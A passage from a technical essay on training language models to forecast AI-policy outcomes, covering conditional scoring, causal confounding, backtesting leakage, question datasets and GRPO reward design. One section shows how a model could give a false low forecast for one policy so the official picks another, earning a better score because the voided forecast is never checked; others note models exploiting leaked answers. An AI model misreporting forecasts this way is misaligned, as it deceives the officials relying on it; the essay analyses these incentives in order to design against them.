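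That would be correct if the two answers were independent once U was known. But if both depend on the same decision by the same companies and always agree, the extra question adds no information, and the forecast should stay at 55%. If both resolve no, the official's forecast would fall to 6% instead of 17.5%. On average, this double counting loses half of the Brier score improvement from C. With three such questions, the expected score is 0.255, which is worse than the 0.24 the official would get by ignoring all of them.

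The safest remedy is to ask for P(U) under every combination of answers, as McCaslin and colleagues did for four questions, but ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations. It takes less work to add one question at a time and judge each by how much it adds to those already answered. Forecasters may disagree about which questions overlap. In Molly's example, someone who explains two crises by a single idea, institutional competence, finds a question about the second redundant, while someone who thinks about each crisis separately needs both questions. She also rules out indicators whose criteria overlap with those of the outcome, because the overlap alone would make them look informative.

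### Scoring a conditional forecast

A forecast of P(U|C) is scored only if C happens. Otherwise the question is void, and prediction markets refund the bets. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, describes a conditional contract that costs $0.12. If the condition holds, the contract pays $1 or nothing, depending on the outcome. Otherwise the buyer gets the $0.12 back.

Only voiding the forecast when C doesn't happen makes 0.55 the official's best report, and it works only if the forecast has no influence on whether C happens. If the scorer compared the forecast with U whether or not C happened, the best report would be P(U), which is 0.40. If the scorer counted a failure of C as a no, the best report would be the probability that C and U both happen, which is 0.33.

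A model can forecast the harm with and without a restriction, but each government either restricts or doesn't, so one of the two forecasts is always void and earns no reward in training. If no government ever tries an option, forecasts of its effects will never earn a reward, however much data there is.

Voiding also creates an incentive to mislead when the forecasts guide the decision. Suppose an official always picks whichever of two policies has the higher forecast chance of success. Policy A would succeed half the time and policy B one time in ten. With honest forecasts, the official picks A and the model's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the model instead gives A 5% and B 10%, the official picks B. The model's expected score improves to 0.09, and nobody checks the false forecast about A. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary proper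 scores fail here because the decision-maker sees the results of only one action.

According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), Chen and Kash showed in 2011 that a strict guarantee of honesty requires giving every option some chance of selection. The scorer then divides each score by the probability that the official would pick that option. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that this gives the forecaster the same expected rewards as separate, properly scored questions about every option. If the official follows the better forecast 95% of the time and picks the other policy 5% of the time, honest forecasts have an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, and the lie about A raises it to 0.54.

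The drawback is that the official sometimes chooses a policy that looks worse. Making such choices rarer doesn't solve the problem, because the scores on them grow larger. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities make the rewards highly variable. In the example, the score for a forecast about the policy that looks worse is multiplied by twenty when the official picks it.

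### Evidence and cause

Even an honest conditional forecast may not give the official the probability they need. P(U|C) is the chance of U after learning that C happened, but the official often needs the chance of U after making C happen, which statisticians write as P(U|do(C)). Dynomight notes that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all.

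The dispute over AI "warning shots" in the conditional trees study involves the same distinction. The experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems shut large numbers of people out of money and elections. The reader who objected accepted that such an event would be evidence of more dangerous AI, but couldn't see why the experts were confident that this evidence outweighed the protective measures the event might prompt. The Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the experts may have expected the response to this type of warning to be too weak, or the event itself to be especially hard to recover from.

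An incident that warns people about dangerous AI can raise experts' forecast of extinction while lowering the risk itself. An official who read that forecast as a claim about causes might decide to hide such incidents from the public. Hiding them would leave the AI systems just as dangerous and prevent the public alarm that might have led to protection.

### A restriction that looks harmful

The same confusion can make a good policy look bad. Suppose danger from AI is high or low with equal chance. Governments adopt a restriction in 80% of high-danger cases and 20% of low-danger ones, because they can see some of the danger. When danger is high, the chance of serious harm is 30% with the restriction and 50% without it. When danger is low, it is 5% and 10%. In 1,000 cases, the expected results are:

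| | Restriction | No restriction |
|---|---|---|
| High danger | 120 harmed of 400 (30%) | 50 harmed of 100 (50%) |
| Low danger | 5 harmed of 100 (5%) | 40 harmed of 400 (10%) |
| All cases | 125 harmed of 500 (25%) | 90 harmed of 500 (18%) |

The restriction reduces harm at both levels of danger, yet harm is more common where governments adopted it, because 80% of the restricted cases were already dangerous, compared with 20% of the unrestricted ones. Danger is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the policy and the outcome. Harm would occur in 17.5% of cases if every government adopted the restriction and in 30% if none did.

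A model trained on these cases without being told the level of danger would score best by forecasting 25% with a restriction and 18% without one, and those forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. A model that gave the causal figures, 17.5% with a restriction and 30% without, would have an average Brier score about 0.01 worse. Training would therefore push the model away from the answer the official needs, and adding more cases of the same kind would make it do so more reliably.

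In *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026) found this pattern in models that forecast shop sales. They explain that a shop may discount more deeply when it expects strong demand, so a model that credits all the extra sales to the low price will forecast well but overstate the effect of price. In simulations with this problem, more data generally improved the forecasts but not the estimated effects of price changes. On real records for breakfast cereals, the model with the lowest forecast error predicted in only 84% of cases that a 10% price rise would reduce sales. An econometric method designed to estimate causal effects forecast less accurately but got the direction right every time.

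Language models can also make a similar mistake. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied models that play people in simulated experiments. In one example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach is technical, the model may start playing a serious athlete, so the two coaches end up with different kinds of client. To detect this, the researchers asked about traits that the treatment couldn't change, such as race, and the answers shifted in several major model families.

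A developer could adapt this test to policy forecasts. The prompt would state that a government adopted a restriction in 2028, or that it didn't, and then ask how dangerous AI systems were in 2027. If the answer depends on the policy, the model is treating the policy as a sign of danger. That is reasonable in a forecast of what will happen, but it would mislead an official deciding whether to adopt the restriction.

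### The dispute over decision markets

Economists and bloggers have argued about this problem for years because of futarchy, a proposal under which voters would choose the goals and conditional prediction markets would be used to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces the idea to an article he published in 1999.

Dynomight argues that conditional prediction markets estimate P(U|C) when the decision requires P(U|do(C)). Suppose Tesla's board is considering firing Elon Musk, which would slightly raise the share price. Traders have heard a rumour that the board's chair wants to ruin him, even at Tesla's expense. If she fired him, the rumour would look true, so traders would expect a lower price after a firing even though the firing itself would raise it.

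Basing the decision on market prices doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In another of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The market's operator will flip the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice on current knowledge, but traders expect someone to find out which way coin B lands before the market closes. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back, so they bid for B as though its chance of landing heads were much higher than 59%. When a user of the forecasting site Manifold tried a version of this, the price of coin B rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

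Hanson agrees that these prices are badly biased, but replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone makes the decision. He suggests avoiding it by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he suggests running a market at each possible moment, with "wait" as an option. The Manifold newsletter also considers the coin example artificial and compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which democracies try to limit without abandoning elections. Dynomight offers a proof that no change to the payouts alone can fix the problem, but accepts that changing how decisions are made can.

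The two largely agree about the coins but disagree about how easily real decisions can avoid the problem. Long-term policy forecasts seem especially exposed. If a model forecasts in 2026 what will happen if a government restricts AI in 2028, two years of news will arrive before the decision and affect it. Hanson would advise asking only about the choice the government faces now, and giving the model everything the government knows.

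Another objection to decision markets, raised in the Manifold newsletter, is that traders who can earn 4% in a savings account have little reason to correct a price on a distant event, particularly if they may only get a refund. This matters less for training because a model has no money tied up in its forecasts.

### Testing the remedies

Randomising the decision removes the link between danger and policy. If all 1,000 governments in the example tossed a coin, harm would occur in 17.5% of restricted cases and 30% of the others, and the conditional forecasts would match the causal ones. Governments are unlikely to agree to this. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes rolling two dice and deciding the policy by coin toss only if both show one. Traders' forecasts for those cases would be causal. But two dice both show one in about 1 of 36 rolls, so only about 28 of the 1,000 cases would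 be left to learn from.

He also proposes a less disruptive scheme, in which a government randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. In the example, this would cancel 25 of the 500 restrictions. Harm would occur in 42% of those cases, compared with 25% where the restriction went ahead, which would reveal the policy's benefit to governments that wanted it. However, the forecasts must be specifically about the random rejections, as a reader of Hanson's post also pointed out. If the scorer mixes those 25 cases with the 500 governments that never wanted a restriction, the harm rate for "no restriction" rises only from 18% to 19%.

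A more practical option is to train on the results of randomised trials that people run anyway. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes prediction markets on one person's self-experiments, including trials of vitamin D and a time-management technique, though the author had scored only two. Such questions would reward causal forecasts, but the forecasts would be about treatments and habits, which are very different from AI regulation.

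When nobody can randomise the decision, the forecaster can adjust for what the government knew when it decided. If the records give the true level of danger, the restriction looks helpful at both levels: harm is 30% with it and 50% without it when danger is high, and 5% and 10% when danger is low. But real records are incomplete. Suppose the forecaster has only a public report that is correct about the level of danger 80% of the time, while governments act on the true level. After adjusting for the report, average harm is still 23% with the restriction and 21% without it. The adjustment removes only about a quarter of the bias, so the restriction still looks harmful even though it actually reduces harm by 12.5 percentage points.

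Models may also fail to use the information they have. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, gave time-series forecasting models the past and future values of a common cause, which is enough for a simple regression to recover the true effect. Compared with providing only past values, this reduced confounding by about two-fifths in one model and not at all in another. Further training on 3,000 synthetic series with known interventions helped much more. One version cut confounding by 52–61% while making ordinary forecasts only 1–3% worse. For language models, Lin and colleagues found that adding relevant background details to the prompt could substantially reduce the bias, but less relevant details sometimes made it worse.

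Another possibility is a natural experiment, which uses an accident that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a quirk of the legislative calendar makes half of governments ten percentage points more likely to adopt the restriction, whatever the danger. Harm would then occur in 20.25% of those cases and 21.5% of the others. Dividing the difference of 1.25 points by the ten-point change in adoption gives the restriction's average effect, a reduction of 12.5 points. However, a difference that small would reach twice its standard error only with about 8,500 cases in each group, and there are only about 200 national governments.

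Even with enough data, using a natural experiment can worsen a model's causal estimates. Hong and colleagues had data on events that shifted prices for reasons unrelated to demand. Most of their models estimated the effect of price better when the researchers used those events to isolate the part of the price linked to hidden demand and gave the models that part. When they simply added the events as extra data, every model's estimates got worse. One model made its best forecasts and its worst causal estimates with the raw data, so a developer choosing by forecast score would have picked that version.

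### From a forecast to a choice

Suppose the official knows that the restriction reduces the chance of harm by 20 percentage points when danger is high and by 5 points when it is low. If the restriction's drawbacks are as bad as a 10-point increase in the chance of harm, the official should restrict only when danger is high. An official who relied on the average reduction of 12.5 points would restrict every time. The official can't learn from the forecasts how bad the drawbacks are compared with the harm, because that depends on how much people value innovation, open research and safety.

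*Beyond Self-Resolution* suggests scoring a recommendation by how valuable the recommended action would be given what later emerges, whether or not the official follows it. If independent tests showed that danger had been high, advice to restrict would score well even if the government had ignored it. This would reward choosing well, but only if the government's decision didn't affect the test results. The scorer would also need to estimate how much harm the rejected option would have caused, and scoring provides no way to check that estimate.

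## Building a training set of resolved questions

A developer who knows which indicators matter still needs thousands of questions with known answers. Past events can supply them because a language model's training text stops at a date called its knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff of June 2024, for example, was not trained on the result of the German election of February 2025. In a method called backtesting, the developer picks a forecast date after the cutoff, say 1 December 2024, gives the model only text published before then, and scores its forecast of the election against the result.

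Backtesting fails if information from after the forecast date reaches the model. This information can leak through the model's training data, the wording of the question or the search results. The model can then earn a high reward by finding or recalling the answer, and training will reinforce that behavior instead of forecasting.

Even a model's training cutoff is hard to determine. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When told its cutoff was November, the model gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, because a released version's parameters rarely change. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) compares 1,942 questions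 that resolved before the cutoffs of three models with 827 that resolved after all three, whose answers the models can't have memorized.

### Questions from prediction markets

Prediction markets supply ready-made questions with dates, resolution criteria and recorded outcomes. In their Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions for training and 1,265 for testing. For each question, they drew a random forecast date between the market's opening and scheduled close, then used a search service to collect headlines from before that date. If a question resolves early, the random date can fall after the event, so anyone copying the method should discard such dates.

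They took three further precautions with the test set:

- Every forecast date in the test set falls after the last training question resolved, so training could not reveal a test answer.
- They kept only questions whose original close date had passed by the time they built the set, because an early resolution can give away the answer.
- They had OpenAI's o3 model look for headlines containing information that nobody should have had on the forecast date, and dropped the questions affected.

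They describe these checks only for the test set. Leaks in the training questions could teach the model shortcuts that don't work on clean questions, though they would not inflate the test score.

The check on headlines matters because search engines handle dates badly. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even if every page is old, which pages a search returns can hint at what happened later. When they searched for "wuhan" and excluded anything after December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

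Search results may also contain the crowd's forecast, such as a market price. A model that copies this price gets little practice at forecasting, even if the price was available on the forecast date and contains no information from after that date. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports an audit of 1,024 evidence summaries. Eight of them (under 1%) contained the current market price or a figure close to it, which is too few to explain the study's main result.

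Many market questions are also of little use for training. Manifold resolved between 1,000 and 6,000 questions a month in the second half of 2024, but over half of each month's questions had fewer than 12 forecasters. Some were personal, such as whether the question's writer would lift weights that day. For a second experiment, Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 automatically generated questions to their 10,000 from Polymarket.

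### Questions written from news

News articles can supply far more questions. Chandak and colleagues built their dataset, OpenForesight, from articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. They took them from Common Crawl's news archive, whose monthly snapshots stay fixed, so later edits can't leak in. Language models did the writing and most of the filtering:

| Stage | Questions remaining |
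|---|---:|
| Draft three questions from each of 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Reject invalid questions | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove leaked answers | 150,500 |
| Remove questions with numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Keep those resolving after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

DeepSeek-v3 wrote the draft questions, each with background, resolution criteria and a short answer copied from the article. One sample question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, rejected 60% of the drafts, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question.

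Over 40% of the questions chosen as best contained the answer word for word, although the instructions forbade it. The second model fixed or rejected about 90% of these, and a text search removed the rest. Chandak and colleagues then trained the same model on different versions of the data. It became worse at forecasting when trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question, but improved when trained on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed. It improved more with only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, though these all came from Forbes, so the choice of outlet may have contributed.

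Late reporting causes leaks that are harder to remove. A newspaper may report an event weeks after it happened, and OpenForesight's recorded resolution date is then too late. For the test questions, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web search look for the true dates, and about 30% of the recorded dates were off by more than a month. The forecasting model receives articles published up to one month before the recorded date, so in such cases those articles may already report the outcome. Chandak and colleagues corrected the dates for the test set but not for the training set, because of the cost. (Writing the training questions had cost about $2,200.)

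To check validity, they gave another model each question with its source article, and it answered 95% correctly. This shows that the answers match the articles, but not that anyone would have thought to ask the questions beforehand. In an earlier news-based dataset, Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. They also trained a small language model from 2021 on the dataset's multiple-choice questions, without giving it any news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the wording alone must have given away many answers.

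OpenForesight reduces this problem by using "who" or "which" questions instead of "whether" questions. But asking who will be confirmed as prime minister assumes that parliament will confirm somebody. A model trained only on such questions gets no practice at judging whether an event will happen, which is often what an official most needs to know. Chandak and colleagues did add 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to their training data.

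Another remedy is to write the questions without hindsight. For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues generated questions using only news published by a chosen date. A separate model with access to later news determined the answers, and they discarded any question it couldn't resolve with high confidence. This produced 5,120 training questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the same procedure for a larger set, in which 27% of the training questions resolved yes. The set therefore includes many events that people considered possible but that didn't happen.

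### Questions that nobody can answer yet

If the model forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, the answer can't leak. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. The model answers them at eight in the evening, and the system looks up the results a day later. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses questions from prediction markets and others generated from about 800 web sources. The generated questions have resolution dates three to seven days ahead.

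With such a short wait, FutureWorld couldn't retrieve a result for 35.65% of its questions, on average, on the following evening, and it discarded them. Some results were late, but other events had been postponed or cancelled. If the question was whether such an event would happen that day, the correct answer was no, and discarding these questions could teach a model that events usually happen on schedule.

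Live questions also need a person or a program to resolve them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably AI agents with web access could write and resolve questions. The agents wrote 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve. Only questions with top marks on all three passed, and removing duplicates left 1,499.

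The system wrote the questions in September and October 2025, about events due by the end of December. In January 2026, three copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved them, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 questions where they disagreed. A human expert then resolved a random sample of 100. In that sample, the system had given two wrong answers and answered two questions that it should have declared void. Bosse and colleagues estimate that the resolver makes errors on 4.9% of questions and that 3.9% of the questions should be void, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. With only 100 questions checked, either rate could be twice as high.

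Other experts rated 149 of the questions. They accepted 75%, considered 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The resolver had the most trouble establishing that something obscure had not happened. For example, one question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to its sanctions lists. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that the Treasury hadn't added them.

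### The bias from early resolution

Keeping only the questions that have resolved can badly distort a training set, even if every answer is correct. Suppose someone writes 1,000 questions, each asking whether a different event will happen within five years. Each year, every event that hasn't happened yet has a 10% chance of happening. After one year, about 100 events have happened and their questions have resolved yes. The other 900 or so remain open because they can't resolve no until the five years are over.

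A developer who collects the resolved questions at this point gets 100 questions, all with the answer yes. A model trained on them would learn to forecast 100%. But the true chance of each event within five years is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

Across all 1,000 questions, forecasting 100% every time would give a Brier score of 0.59, compared with 0.24 for forecasting 41%. Waiting longer doesn't help much before the end of the fifth year, because the 344 questions resolved after four years will all be yes and the 590 noes resolve only when the fifth year ends.

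The bias is harder to spot in a mixed set. Suppose the developer also has 1,000 one-year questions about similar events, of which 100 resolved yes and 900 no. Adding the 100 early yeses raises the share of yeses from 10% to 18%, which still looks plausible.

The developer can avoid this bias by selecting questions by the close date their writers originally set. After one year, the training set would include all the one-year questions and none of the five-year ones, whether or not they had resolved. Paleka and colleagues' more general rule is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by now. Including questions because they resolved early can also bias the answers towards no. A question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could resolve early only if she died. Similarly, a question about whether a company will keep publishing its models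 until 2031 can resolve early only if the company stops. Paleka and colleagues found that early resolution revealed the answer to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

The developer can still use some of the discarded material by turning each of the 1,000 five-year questions into a one-year question about the same event, which gives 100 yeses and 900 noes. All the questions must have the same new deadline, because choosing deadlines after looking at the results would bring the bias back. But this gives the model practice only at one-year forecasts.

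### What the sets leave out

Most of these questions have very short horizons. FutureWorld's resolve the next day, and those in *Future-as-Label* resolve within days or several weeks. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports a median horizon of eight days for the training part of its Forecast-Dojo dataset. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), 171 of 345 questions have horizons longer than 90 days, but that is a small test set, and even 90 days is far short of the five years that matter to the official.

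Slow trends are also underrepresented, because news outlets report events. A gap between open and closed models that narrows by a week each month may never produce a headline. OpenForesight's rule against numerical answers makes this worse. The rule removed about 88,000 questions, more than half of those left at that stage, presumably including many about prices, revenues and growth rates. Two-thirds of the remaining answers are names of people or places.

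When events are rare, resolution errors can make false yeses outnumber true ones. Suppose 1,000 questions each have a 1% chance of a yes, and the resolver mislabels 2% of yeses and 2% of noes. It will record about ten true yeses and 20 false ones. The forecast with the best expected score is then about 3%, three times the true chance. Overestimating by two percentage points barely matters for an election, but it could matter a great deal for a catastrophe.

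Which subjects the questions cover depends on what interests traders and editors. Polymarket's questions lean towards cryptocurrency and sport, while Metaculus has more on technology. Forbes and the Hindustan Times supplied three-quarters of OpenForesight's articles, partly because Reuters and the Associated Press don't allow scraping. Bosse and colleagues got many questions about regulation, diplomacy and the courts by starting from news, but they acknowledge that this method favours current affairs over science and technology.

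### The shrinking window

A backtest needs a forecast date after the model's cutoff and an answer by today, so its horizon can't be longer than the time between the cutoff and today. In October 2026, a developer using a model with a January 2026 cutoff can backtest questions with horizons of up to nine months. A five-year question would need a model with a 2021 cutoff.

The window is shrinking because developers now train on more recent text and replace their models sooner. This restricts longer questions the most. A six-month question can start at any time in the first 12 months of an 18-month window, but only in the first three months of a nine-month window, so halving the window removes three-quarters of the possible starting dates.

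Datasets also go out of date. OpenForesight stops in April 2025, so for a model with a 2026 cutoff, all 52,183 questions are about events before the cutoff. Its makers expected this and published the method so that others could repeat it, as *AlphaBet* does with more recent news. A developer could also train an older model, which has a longer period between its cutoff and today, but would then have to show that the results apply to newer and more capable models. Paleka and colleagues warn that backtesting may become impossible if companies update their models continuously. Live questions would still work, but developers would have to wait five years for a five-year question to resolve.

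### Weighting the set towards strategic indicators

Within these limits, a developer can still choose questions closer to the official's problem. Bosse and colleagues' system accepts any text as a starting point, so the developer could give it licence terms, chip export rules and draft laws instead of general news. One useful template would be "Within 90 days of this closed model's release, will an open model match its score on Epoch AI's index?" The developer could ask this about every major release that came after the cutoff and is at least 90 days old.

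To balance the set, FutureWorld sorts questions by subject and gives each subject as equal a share as possible. It also groups similar questions and keeps one from each group. A developer could replace the subjects with the drivers of the strategic question, such as computing power and willingness to publish.

Drivers needn't get equal shares of the questions, but a few broad levels of priority seem safer than exact weights based on value of information. In the earlier example, the question about publishing was about 12 times as valuable to the official as the one about a legal ban, so exact weights would mean 1,200 questions on publishing for every 100 on bans. That ratio is very sensitive to the official's conditional forecasts. Also, a question that is informative for the official isn't necessarily good practice for a model, since a model that already forecasts publishing decisions well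 may gain little from another thousand questions about them.

Whatever the weights, they must not depend on how the questions resolved. A developer who wants more practice on rare events might be tempted to include every yes ten times. For events with a 1% chance, the forecast with the best score would then be

(10 × 0.01) / (10 × 0.01 + 0.99) = 9.2%.

Giving extra weight to a whole category, including all its noes, doesn't have this effect.

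Concentrating on a few indicators also reduces how much a model can learn from the set, because many of the questions will depend on the same events. If the outcomes of 1,000 equally likely events have a pairwise correlation of only 0.05, their average is about as noisy as that of 20 independent outcomes. A thousand questions about three AI companies could easily be that correlated. The developer could add similar questions from other industries, such as how quickly competitors match a new chip or drug. Their outcomes would be more independent, but the questions would be less like the one the official has to answer.

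## Training a language model on forecast outcomes

A developer can begin training once they have questions with known answers. Most recent studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### One training step

Suppose a training question is whether an open-weight model will match a certain closed model's score on Epoch AI's index by 31 March 2026. The prompt contains the question, its resolution criteria, a forecast date of 1 January 2026 and news articles from before that date. The model being trained writes four answers, each with reasoning and a final probability. The reasoning in one answer may focus on how quickly open developers caught up last time, and in another on a shortage of chips. Suppose the four probabilities are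 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and an open model did match the score in time.

The reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better: −0.01, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.36. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, −0.155, from each of these. The difference is the answer's advantage:

| Forecast | Advantage after a yes | Advantage after a no | Average advantage if the true chance is 70% |
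|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 |
| 0.7 | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 |
| 0.6 | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 |
| 0.4 | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 |

Training then makes the tokens in the first two answers more likely and those in the other two less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Most versions limit how far a single update can change any token's probability.

If the true chance was 70%, this update favours the overconfident 0.9 over the accurate 0.7, even though 0.7 does better on average, as the last column shows. Subtracting the group's average reduces the noise by removing the luck that all four answers share when an event surprises everyone. *AlphaBet* includes a proof that, with G answers per question, the subtraction keeps the direction of the expected update and shrinks it to 1 − 1/G of its size, or three-quarters with four answers.

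Training on the same question more than once can teach the model what happened instead of how to forecast it. In their Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues found that further passes caused severe overfitting, so they used each question once, in date order. The order may matter less, since Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

With live questions, such as FutureWorld's, the update has to wait until the outcome is known.

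### Learning from the better forecasts

Researchers trained forecasting models on outcomes before they used reinforcement learning to do it. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues had a model write several reasoned forecasts for each past question. They kept the forecasts with better Brier scores than the crowd's, then trained the model to imitate them. This method requires a crowd forecast for every question. It also tends to select extreme forecasts that happened to be right, since a forecast of 95% beats a crowd's 70% whenever the event happens. Anyone using the method therefore has to limit how far the selected forecasts differ from the crowd's.

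*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* introduced a training method that doesn't need crowd forecasts. The model wrote pairs of forecasts for the same question, and preference training raised its probability of generating the one closer to the outcome relative to the other. With fewer than 10,000 training samples, accuracy rose by 7–10%, and a 14-billion-parameter model roughly matched GPT-4o.

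Such comparisons record which forecast scored better, but not by how much. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, preference training therefore favours a forecast of 0.9 over one of 0.7, because 0.9 scores better whenever the event happens, even though 0.7 has the better Brier score on average.

Training a language model on comparisons between outcomes can make its probabilities less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation of a robot arm. The model initially estimated the risk of an accident to within 2.4 percentage points. Further training on truthful judgments about which of two described outcomes was closer to what happened moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the conditions in question. An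 outcome that never occurs can still win a comparison if it resembles what happened more than the other outcome does. When training used the same comparisons but took account of the judge's rule, the shift was at most 1.4 points.

The model in the experiment compared outcomes rather than forecasts, so the size of the distortion is weak evidence about event forecasting. But the experiment shows that truthful feedback isn't enough if the training objective has the wrong optimum.

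### A small model against the market

In their Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues used the Brier score itself as the reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with three methods. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. The variant they call Modified GRPO omits the division. ReMax subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, also without dividing. Among the models trained on the 10,000 market questions, the ReMax version was the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.199.

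They then added 100,000 generated questions and combined seven answers from the ReMax model to each test question. On the 1,265 test questions, the results were:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 14-billion-parameter model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
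| Polymarket price on the forecast date | 0.151 | 0.043 |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten groups by probability. For each group, they calculated the gap between the mean forecast and the share of events that happened, then averaged these gaps.

The trained model beat o1, a leading reasoning model of the time that Turtel and colleagues think was 10 to 100 times larger. But it closed only about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. The drop from 0.199 to 0.190 came from using the extra questions and combining seven answers together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

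Training with standard GRPO made the model severely overconfident. It placed 39.3% of its forecasts within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. For a question on whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with Emmanuel Macron, the model's reasoning described the chance as "almost zero", and its forecast was 0.000. Another output gave a probability of 1 "unless I'm missing something".

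Training with modified GRPO reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some of the model's reasoning turned into gibberish. In an answer about the quarterback Patrick Mahomes, the model switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence. The Brier score doesn't penalize this, because it evaluates only the final probability. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for stray foreign text, random characters and missing explanations. In the larger training run with these penalties, they report that 13.1% of forecasts were extreme and that there was less gibberish, though some broken phrases remained. An official who wants to check the reasoning behind a probability would need such penalties, even if they didn't improve accuracy.

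### Why dividing by the spread distorts probabilities

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives more influence to questions where the rewards differ little. This can help in mathematics, where the correct answer is the same every time, but it undermines the scoring rule when events are uncertain. In the earlier example with four forecasts, the standard deviation is 0.130 after a yes and 0.236 after a no, so dividing by it shrinks the penalty for a confident wrong forecast relative to the gain from a confident right one. If the true chance is 70%, the division raises the average advantage of forecasting 0.9 from −0.005 to +0.33, which is higher than the +0.31 for the accurate forecast of 0.7.

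With only two answers per question, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart they are. The update then contains no more information about the size of the errors than preference training does.

Bereket and Leskovec showed in 2025 that this division can cause overconfidence on yes-or-no questions. *AlphaBet* extends their analysis to questions with any number of possible outcomes. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, given the evidence the model has found, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the model's scores across its answers if k happens. With large groups, the update pushes towards a distorted probability

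q̃(k) = [q(k)/(σ(k) + ε)] / Σⱼ [q(j)/(σ(j) + ε)],

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An outcome gets too much weight if the scores vary little when it happens.

Now suppose an event has a true chance of 0.8 and the model's forecasts cluster tightly around 0.8, with a small standard deviation s. If the event happens, the Brier score is (1 − p)², which changes at a rate of 2(1 − p) as the forecast p changes. If it doesn't happen, the score is p², which changes at a rate of 2p. Near p = 0.8, the two spreads are therefore about

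σ(yes) = 2 × 0.2 × s = 0.4s and σ(no) = 2 × 0.8 × s = 1.6s.

Ignoring ε, the common factor s cancels, which leaves a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2 for yes and 0.2/1.6 = 0.125 for no. The distorted target is

2/(2 + 0.125) = 0.94.

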